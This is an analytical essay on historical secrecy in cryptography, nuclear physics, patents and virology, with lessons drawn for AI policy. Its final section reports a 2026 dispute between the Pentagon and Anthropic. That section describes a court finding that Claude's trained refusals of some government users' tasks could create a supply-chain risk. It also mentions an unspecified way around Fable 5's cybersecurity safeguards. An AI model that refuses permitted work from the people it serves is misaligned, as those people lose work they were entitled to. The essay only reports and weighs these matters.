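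The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had not seen the secret evidence and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they sent them to a journal, and the agency would return them promptly with any objections. An author who disagreed could appeal to five reviewers, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and was free to ignore the advice. Hellman voted in favour. Davida wrote a dissent, arguing that officials could not separate basic research from knowledge useful in real ciphers, and that voluntary review might become compulsory.

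The NSA reviewed about 46 papers in the first year or so and objected to only two. The authors settled both cases with the agency. Davida's fear of compulsion did not come true, and Johnson adds that the agency once helped Shamir get rid of a secrecy order. But the agency was not satisfied, because its officials worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be circulated before they could object. Authors sent their work to the journal and the NSA at the same time, so a paper like the one on RSA would have reached colleagues before the NSA had finished reading it. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the arrangement lasted about a decade and broke down as uses for encryption multiplied.

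The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. In 1980 Inman told the NSF that publishing work proposed by Adleman and Rivest could harm national security, and offered to discuss NSA funding for it. Adleman feared that the NSA would classify his results. The NSF funded both projects, but asked Adleman to report anything that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials examined it. MIT negotiated different wording for Rivest. The university already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

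### The attack that stayed secret for sixteen years

One discovery from the same period stayed secret for much longer. In 1973 the US government asked companies to propose a standard cipher for unclassified data. The NSA gave the chief designer of IBM's cipher a security clearance and worked on the cipher with him, and it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES uses one shared secret key and scrambles text in 16 rounds, each of which replaces small groups of bits using eight substitution tables.

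IBM's designers knew by 1974 of an attack now called *differential cryptanalysis*. The attacker gets the victim's system to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a few chosen bits, then compares the results. If one of the cipher's tables turns a given input difference into a particular output difference unusually often, the attacker can work out which keys would produce the pattern. IBM chose its tables to make such patterns rare. At the NSA's request, the company did not explain its choices, because doing so would have revealed the attack.

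Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, both then in Israel, rediscovered the method and published it in 1990. Several other ciphers proved very weak against it, including FEAL, which a Japanese company had designed without knowing about the attack. DES resisted it well. The best version of Biham and Shamir's attack needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, or about 1,100 terabytes of text that the victim would have to encrypt for the attacker. Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that the designers of DES had known about the method when they designed it.

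The NSA probably gained more from the secret than GCHQ ever did from public-key encryption. It could use the attack against foreign ciphers while American banks were protected from it, although the NSA has not disclosed which ciphers it broke this way. But the secrecy also made academics suspicious. Nobody would explain the tables, and some accused the NSA of building in a trap door that would let it read everything. A Senate inquiry cleared the agency, but the argument continued.

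The academics had better grounds to complain about the length of the key. The NSA had wanted IBM to shorten it from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56, Corrigan-Gibbs writes. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit cipher has 1/256 as many as a 64-bit one. Critics estimated that a machine costing about $9 million could find a key by trying them all. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the agency had tampered with DES to weaken it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built such a machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours.

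GCHQ's secret was also harder than IBM's to use without revealing it. IBM could protect every DES user from the attack without telling any of them about it. A public-key system becomes useful when other people adopt it too, so GCHQ would have had to explain its system to outsiders to get most of the benefit.

### Export limits in the 1990s

By the 1990s officials had largely stopped trying to restrict papers on cryptography, but they still restricted programs. The State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition, so a company needed a licence to export it. Permission was much easier to get if the company limited keys to 40 bits. Netscape therefore offered a web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to foreigners. In 1995 a French student used about 120 computers to break a message from the foreign version in eight days.

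In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email and files. Someone posted it on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies. Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, because the authorities did not restrict printed books in the same way. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

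Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to post Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Three years later, an appeals court agreed by two votes to one.

In November 1996, President Clinton tried to make the controls easier to defend. He moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's export list. His order stated that the government controlled encryption software because of what it could do, regardless of any information in it. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover users' keys.

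Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export them in a printed book but needed a licence to post them online. He sued and lost in 1998, when a judge held that source code mainly makes a computer do something. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed the decision and ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

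By then the government had given up most of the controls. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell ordinary encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world, after one technical review. Programmers could post public source code if they notified the government. The appeals court had already withdrawn its ruling in Bernstein's case so that more judges could rehear the case. It sent the case back to the trial court to consider under the new rules, and a judge dismissed it in 2003. The Supreme Court never decided whether the controls were constitutional.

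The lawsuits and companies that were losing sales both put pressure on the government. Foreign suppliers also offered encryption. Johnson writes that DES had spread widely outside the United States despite the export limits, and cites a 1994 study that counted 1,952 products in 33 countries. Officials could not keep foreigners from learning the mathematics, but they kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for several years. Some browsers and websites still supported the weak export-grade keys after the rules ended, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick them into using those keys, which by then were easy to break.

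### What carries over to AI

Cryptographers could use a new method on an ordinary computer once they understood it. PGP ran on a home computer, so one upload was enough to defeat the export limit in practice. But a frontier AI laboratory needs a data centre for its largest training runs, and a government can restrict chips far more easily than a paper. The failure of export limits on encryption is therefore poor evidence that limits on AI hardware would fail.

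The history of cryptography controls is better evidence about open weights. Like PGP, open weights are files that anyone can copy, and small models run on a good home computer. A ban on exporting weights that a developer has already posted would face the same problem as the case against Zimmermann. The largest models need more expensive machines, but many foreign companies could rent those. Junger's and Bernstein's cases would give a developer only partial help in court, because both concerned source code that people can read, unlike weights.

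The conflict over publication has also changed. Hellman and Davida wanted to publish and had universities to support them, but the leading AI companies now withhold many of their methods by choice, so a government that wanted secrecy would often have their cooperation. The closest precedent in cryptography for an unpublished training method is differential cryptanalysis, which IBM used to improve a product without revealing how. But cryptography was a much smaller field then than AI is now, and fewer people were looking for what IBM had found.

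Voluntary review would work differently in AI. Wallerstein warned that cryptography was an unusual case, with a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and one agency that understood them all. No agency could read every AI paper. An agency could review the work of the few companies that train the most powerful models, but those companies already withhold many of the results it would worry about. The NSA's influence over grants is also hard to copy, since these companies fund their own research.

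Cryptographers also argue for openness on security grounds. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows how it works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) applies lessons from computer security to AI, arguing that outsiders find flaws that a system's makers miss, and that hiding a flaw does not stop an attacker from discovering it. This supports letting outsiders test AI models and publish the failures they find.

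The benefit of public scrutiny is a weaker argument for publishing every method that makes AI more capable. Scrutiny makes a cipher more trustworthy, and ciphers are mainly used to protect people. A better way to train AI agents to find software flaws could help attackers as much as defenders, no matter how many experts had checked it. Hall and colleagues also point out that security researchers usually tell a system's owner about a flaw and allow time to fix it before they publish. Nobody can issue a similar fix for a training method that makes models better at designing weapons.

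Officials in the 1970s also misjudged the danger and the benefit of publication. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners took up strong encryption more slowly than he had feared, because "You had a supply but no demand for it." He had been puzzled that academics cared about encryption, since he thought its only customers were governments and drug dealers. After thieves stole parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter, he said that if he had the decision again, he would ask how quickly companies could get strong encryption. The NSA had judged publication mainly by its effect on interception. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recalls a broader scientific review, which concluded in 1982 that secrecy would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology and security.

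## What did secrecy achieve and cost in other sciences?

Unlike cryptography, building atomic bombs requires rare materials and altering viruses requires a laboratory, so a government can control access to these as well as to the ideas. In a third case, American officials kept thousands of patent applications secret during the Second World War, enough for economists to measure some of the harm from secrecy.

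### The campaign to keep fission secret

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium atom by a neutron, which is a particle from the core of an atom. If each split released two or more new neutrons, those neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction and release enormous energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and now lived in New York, campaigned to keep such results from Germany. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs his campaign from letters and interviews.

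In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group, that physicists might have to stop publishing. Szilard said he would send a cable if they decided to. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed he had dropped the idea, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, both at Columbia University, had found the same. Fermi thought scientists had a moral duty to publish, but he agreed to delay the American papers because Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, outnumbered him.

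Szilard's group then proposed a pact. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Szilard later suggested paying young physicists extra, because they would give up the most by not publishing. Leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington accepted the pact.

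In early April, Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official 1945 account, attributes his refusal to a letter that an American journal had published before everyone had joined. Weart found several more reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his team doubted that every laboratory would obey a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. The team worried that they might lose funding for nuclear power if others published first. They also expected privately circulated copies of papers to reach Germany, and they thought a bomb was many years away.

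On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Three German scientists wrote to their government in two letters, and the physicist George Thomson warned the British government. Both countries soon had official research programmes. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of reactions to the discovery, notes that people everywhere already knew a bomb might be possible. Szilard could therefore have hidden only the measurements, but these gave governments a reason to spend money.

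### What did silence hide from Germany?

American physicists accepted secrecy voluntarily a year later. In the spring of 1940 Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, proposed a review committee under the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Journal editors sent him papers they were unsure about, and he circulated those on fission to a small group that decided whether to publish. He told editors that he expected to print the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. The editors agreed to the arrangement partly because Germany was then defeating France. Smyth reports that the system still existed in June 1945, though by then most physicists were doing war work and had little to submit.

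The committee was too late to stop a paper of 15 June 1940 on neptunium, which forms after uranium absorbs a neutron. Neptunium turns into plutonium, the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb. Louis Turner of Princeton had just predicted such an explosive element, and Szilard persuaded him to hold back his paper. But others could reach the same idea. In July the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that a reactor could produce a new explosive element, and in December John Cockcroft recommended that the British investigate plutonium.

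Weart thinks another withheld result may have mattered more. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Fermi was furious when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but his university persuaded him to do it. German scientists made their own measurements, concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which was so scarce that they never got enough. Werner Heisenberg, who led much of the German work, later blamed a mistaken experiment by his colleague Walther Bothe.

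*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) disputes that explanation. According to EPJ's summary of the research, both sides were still using incorrect figures for carbon in 1942. The Americans had graphite made from petroleum coke. The Germans made theirs from coal, and it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. It was therefore reasonable for the Germans to give up on graphite, given the material they had. Fermi's result would have shown them that purer graphite was worth the trouble, but they would still have had to produce it.

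The silence also misled scientists on the Allied side. French scientists who escaped to Britain favoured heavy water, and the British followed them in treating carbon as an unlikely choice. Germany's failure to build a bomb does not prove that American secrecy worked. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found hardly anything published on that question, and points out that Germany might have had information that its officials ignored or did not believe. Germany also never committed the money and factories that a bomb required.

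### What did the Soviet Union learn?

Early in 1942, Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet air force, noticed that the leading American fission researchers had stopped publishing. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported on British plans. But it shows that when researchers across a field stop publishing, outsiders can infer that the field has become important.

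The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Its managers told most of them only what they needed for their own jobs. This did not stop spying by scientists, who knew much more. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, and Ted Hall, who was 19, separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Both were communists, and neither began spying for money. Altogether, spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material.

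Having two sources reassured Soviet officials that the design was not an American trick. The design also helped them get around a shortage of uranium. Britain and the United States had tried to buy up the world's best ore, but the Soviet Union could make plutonium from what was left. A simpler bomb would have needed a rare form of uranium that was slower and more expensive to extract. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that espionage saved it one or two years. Soviet engineers still took four years after the war to find the ore and build the reactors and factories.

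The American government itself published a good deal. It released Smyth's report on 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Officials thought that citizens should know about such an important weapon and that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of the contents anyway. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also wanted clear limits on what its scientists could discuss, because he feared a stream of uncontrolled disclosures without them.

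The Smyth Report left out the design of the plutonium bomb but described several ways of producing the explosive material. Soviet engineers used it as a list of problems to solve and as a textbook for new staff. Groves had thought mainly about technical details, while his critics worried more about the time a rival would save by knowing which approaches had worked. The Soviet use of the report supports the critics' view. Even without the report, every government would have learned from the bombing of Hiroshima that a bomb was possible.

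Scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory warned officials that the ideas could not stay secret. According to CERN Courier, they argued that many countries could make bombs if they could get the explosive material. Eighty years later, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although much of the basic physics is in textbooks. Treaties, alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also explain why so few countries have built them.

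### How a journalist worked out the hydrogen bomb

American scientists found a workable design for the hydrogen bomb in 1951, and the government kept it secret. In 1978 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist and former Air Force pilot, set out to reconstruct it for *The Progressive*. He had no security clearance. He read encyclopaedia articles and other public documents, toured weapons factories with official permission, and questioned scientists and employees until he had a coherent design.

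The judge who temporarily stopped Morland's article in March 1979 accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he feared that it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. The government was struggling to keep the information secret. During the case, a researcher found a sensitive weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where the bomb had been designed. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter about the bomb's design, written by a computer programmer named Chuck Hansen, and the government dropped the case. The article appeared in November.

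The secret had been kept from the public for 28 years, but by then the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all built hydrogen bombs. Morland showed that a patient outsider could assemble a secret from harmless-looking pieces. By suing, the government confirmed that he was close to the truth. There is no sign that any country built a bomb because of his article. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so a reader would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium.

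### What secrecy orders cost inventors

The patent office used secrecy orders far more heavily during the Second World War than it does now. Gross (2022) studied what happened to the inventors who received them in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. Officials issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications. The share was far higher in some fields, reaching 61% in the peak year among radar applications that later became patents.

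Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out patents from the Manhattan Project because most stayed secret for much longer. He compared the secret patents with others filed in the same year and technical class. He also compared them with about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but not restricted.

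Gross measured later invention by counting how often other patents cited each patent. Secret patents received over 50% more citations than ordinary ones because officials had tended to pick important inventions, so a simple comparison would have made secrecy look beneficial. Gross instead used differences in how long inventions were secret. Officials lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 was secret for only a few months.

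Among companies without wartime research contracts, patents kept secret for longer were less likely to be cited. Measured against similar patents of the same year, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited at least once than those from 1940, which were kept secret for longer. Gross found no such effect for research contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions with military suppliers. The difference was clearest in citations from patents filed three or four years after the secret ones, and then faded. Secrecy seems to have delayed or prevented some early improvements, but inventors did not permanently forget the technology.

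Companies also turned away from fields in which their applications had been made secret. A company that had all its wartime applications in a field made secret was about 30 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the early 1950s than a company that was barely affected. The effect was strongest for small companies and those without research contracts. Some may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross doubts that this explains most of the drop, because large companies, which can switch to trade secrets more easily, were less affected.

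He had less evidence on sales. He searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. The difference had disappeared by 1949. This suggests that secrecy delayed some products, though Du Pont was only one company and its competitors may have sold substitutes.

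The orders also seem to have kept information out of public view. Gross traced 1,143 new technical terms through later patents and a large collection of books. Terms from secret patents became much more common after the orders ended in 1945, while terms from patents that officials had considered making secret but did not showed no similar increase. But German spies could have learned of an invention even if its terms didn't appear in books. The total harm from the orders is also uncertain, because the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war.

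### Does secrecy also slow invention in peacetime?

de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, asked a similar question about 2,542 patents from 1982 to 2000 that had been under secrecy orders. Nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, so they looked one step back, at the older patents on which the secret inventions were based.

Suppose two patents from 1985 have the same number of citations by 1988. That year, one inspires an invention that becomes secret, and the other inspires an invention that the patent office publishes as usual. If disclosure helps inventors, more of them should later build on the second 1985 patent, because they can see the invention it inspired.

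De Rassenfosse and colleagues compared 505 older patents that led to an invention kept under a secrecy order for at least three years with 1,244 that led to a public one. During the secrecy, the first group received 1.35 fewer citations per patent, a reduction equal to 41% of the average for the whole sample. The estimated reduction was 29% with a different statistical method. The gap remained five years after the secret patents became public. Secrecy orders shorter than a year had no detectable effect, as expected, because patents at that time took about two years to become public anyway.

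Citations fell even among companies that did no research for the Defense Department. Those companies had less reason to expect secrecy orders, so the fall is less likely to have happened only because companies in sensitive fields received such orders or stopped applying for patents. Officials chose what to make secret, so the matching cannot rule out every difference between the two groups. The study is therefore stronger evidence that secrecy slows later invention than that the loss was exactly 41%.

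### The dispute over the bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets because flu affects them much as it affects people. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which mutations to watch for in the wild. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

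In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked both journals to publish the conclusions but withhold details that would let others repeat the work. It could not compel them. It hoped that health officials and selected scientists could still receive the full papers. Flu researchers agreed in January to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

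The plan for limited access failed because American officials could not find a practical way to share the details with the right people around the world while keeping them from everyone else. Freedom-of-information law might have forced the government to release them, and export law restricts unpublished research more than published work. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

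The American board reconsidered in March, after the teams had revised their papers. Fouchier had made it clearer that ferrets which caught his virus through the air did not die. Members also gave weight to how the papers could help people monitor wild viruses, some of which already had one or more of the mutations. The board approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May.

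The Dutch government told Fouchier that, under European rules against spreading biological weapons, he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*, which is based in Washington. Fouchier argued that the rules exempted basic research, and at first said he would publish without permission. He applied under protest in April and got the licence within days. *Science* published the paper in June. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed the licence, but an appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving the legal question open.

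The dispute delayed publication of the details by about half a year. By the time officials objected, reviewers and colleagues had seen drafts, and Fouchier had described the results at a conference. The US government responded in March 2012 with a policy that requires its agencies to look for dangerous experiments with certain microbes when they fund the research, before anyone has results to publish.

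### How similar is AI?

The cases differ in how many people knew the secret and in what an outsider needed to use it.

| Secret | Who knew | Scarce materials or equipment | Other routes to the same result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1940 | Perhaps dozens of physicists | Uranium, and pure graphite or heavy water | Several moderators and explosives | Up to about five years |
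| Plutonium bomb | Many scientists inside a very large project | Plutonium | A uranium bomb | Spies passed it on before the first test |
| Hydrogen bomb | Weapons scientists in several countries | An atomic bomb and special materials | Other countries developed their own | 28 years in public, about four from the Soviet Union |
| Wartime patents | Inventors, their companies and officials | Varied by invention | Often a competing product | Mostly up to five years |
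| H5N1 methods | Two teams, reviewers and officials | Virus samples and a secure laboratory | The two teams used different methods | About six months |

The history of nuclear weapons is weak evidence about how long a limit on AI chips would work. Few countries built bombs even after the physics became public, which gives hope to people who want to limit AI by controlling chips. But chipmakers sell huge numbers of chips for civilian use, and cloud companies rent them to strangers. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs for a given result, whereas nobody has found a way to make a nuclear bomb without uranium or plutonium.

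AI companies can give rivals valuable information just by showing that something works, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The American government did the same when it showed at Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked. The physicists of 1940 could stay silent more easily than AI companies can, because they had nothing to sell and most of them feared the same enemy.

The patent studies give the best estimate of what other inventors lose when a company hides a training method. They probably overstate the company's own loss, because secrecy orders often kept inventors from selling their products, whereas an AI company can sell access to a model while keeping its training method secret. AI researchers also change jobs and rediscover one another's ideas, which may reduce the harm secrecy does to later work. Neither study covers a field in which a few companies own most of the equipment needed to use an invention.

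The flu papers resemble open weights more than a method for training a frontier model. A well-equipped virology laboratory could have followed them without spending billions, just as someone who downloads a model can skip the training run. The papers still show how hard it is to share details only with trusted people once a paper is finished. An AI company or government that wanted to restrict a dangerous result would have a better chance if it agreed on the rules before the experiment began.

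## Can a government take over or command an AI company?

A government that cannot make a training method secret may still try to control the company that uses it. It can refuse to buy from the company, cut off its foreign customers, order it to fill military contracts first or, in the extreme case, buy or seize it. This section lists the main American powers from mild to severe.

| Power | Legal basis | What the government gains | Main limit |
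|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing terms | Freedom to choose suppliers | Use of a model on terms both sides accept | The company can refuse to sell |
| Exclusion from contracts | Two laws on supply-chain risk | Pressure on the company | The laws' definitions and procedures, and the Constitution |
| Export order | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | A veto over foreign users | It cannot make the company supply anything |
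| Compelled production | Defense Production Act of 1950 | First place in the queue for a product or service | It may not cover a product the company doesn't sell |
| Shareholding | Agreement with the company | Votes or vetoes, depending on the terms | Money and the company's consent |
| Nationalisation | A new act of Congress, in most cases | Weights, machines, patents and files | Fair compensation, and staff can resign |

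In the first half of 2026, the Trump administration used the second and third of these powers against Anthropic, after threatening to use the fourth.

### "All lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision. With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the two signed an agreement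 worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. Hegseth held that the president and the military should decide how to use a lawful tool, and that a supplier should have no veto. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier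 if it preferred one.

A buyer is entitled to insist on its terms, and if the Pentagon had done only that, Anthropic would have lost a customer. But at a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from working with the Pentagon and its partners. Alternatively, he might declare the company essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

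On 26 February Amodei publicly refused. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. A government has more power as a buyer when more companies are willing to sell, because it loses less if one refuses.

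### Why did two courts disagree?

Anthropic received notices of two formal designations on 4 March, each under a different law. It challenged them in separate courts because challenges under one of the laws must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. The statute at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's instructions for an earlier version of the law referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition, and that the statute did not let Hegseth forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

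The Pentagon had justified the designation in a four-page memorandum, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Anthropic showed that it cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and cannot alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it.

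Lin found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She concluded that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She gave weight to officials' actions as well as their writing. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, the Pentagon official who had written the memorandum emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said "we are very close here". Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

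On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary, because the law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product (Mondaq, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, an American company can create a supply-chain risk by openly training its model to refuse certain tasks.

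MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Claude's refusal of some tasks requested by government users helped persuade Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, as did a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce contractual limits through training, so officials could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

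| Question | District court in California, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts as a risk? | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Did it matter that Anthropic cannot change a deployed model? | Yes, it undermined the Pentagon's account of the danger | No, because Anthropic trains the model before delivery |
| Did the Pentagon's procedural failures matter? | Yes | No, because they would not have changed the decision |
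| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The different statutes explain the disagreement in the first row but not the one in the last, where both courts applied the First Amendment to largely the same events. Lin considered the whole campaign, including the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from private companies. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower measure, which was easier to see as a dispute between a buyer and a supplier. But a buyer who merely dislikes a contract term can buy elsewhere without calling the supplier a security threat.

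The courts also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin noted that the limits in the Pentagon's usage policy were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas was concerned with what the company could build into the model before delivery. Both can be right, because a company with no access to a model after delivery may still have trained it to refuse. On the factual question of whether the Pentagon's own tests would catch such refusals, the evidence in Lin's court favoured Anthropic, because the government had not explained why its tests would be inadequate.

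Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting from the D.C. Circuit's ruling, argued that Congress passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for use against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Nearly every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so her objection applies to them as well as to Anthropic.

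The two rulings leave the Pentagon with a narrower ban than Hegseth announced. Lin's injunction still blocks the broader designation. Under the law that the D.C. Circuit considered, officials can bar Claude from Pentagon work one contract at a time. A company that builds aircraft for the Air Force may have to remove Claude from that project but can probably still use it in its accounts department, according to Mondaq.

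On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either before the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a statute about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November and said the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He notes that the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

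### The order to cut off foreign users

Under President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, developers could choose whether to let the government review a model before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power to restrict two models that Anthropic had already released.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes the directive, which required Anthropic to suspend access to the two products for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available to a more limited group.

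According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit what Fable 5 will do on certain cybersecurity tasks. The company called the problem narrow and said the government had not supported its position with details in writing. A US official confirmed that the directive existed. Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export controls to restrict a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

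Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. A rule based on nationality is hard to apply to a model that customers reach over the internet. If an American software company connected Fable 5 to a tool used by its engineers in several countries, Anthropic would see the company's requests but not the nationality of the person behind each one. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the directive also covered foreigners in the United States. Anthropic's older models remained available, and access to the suspended ones returned after 18 days.

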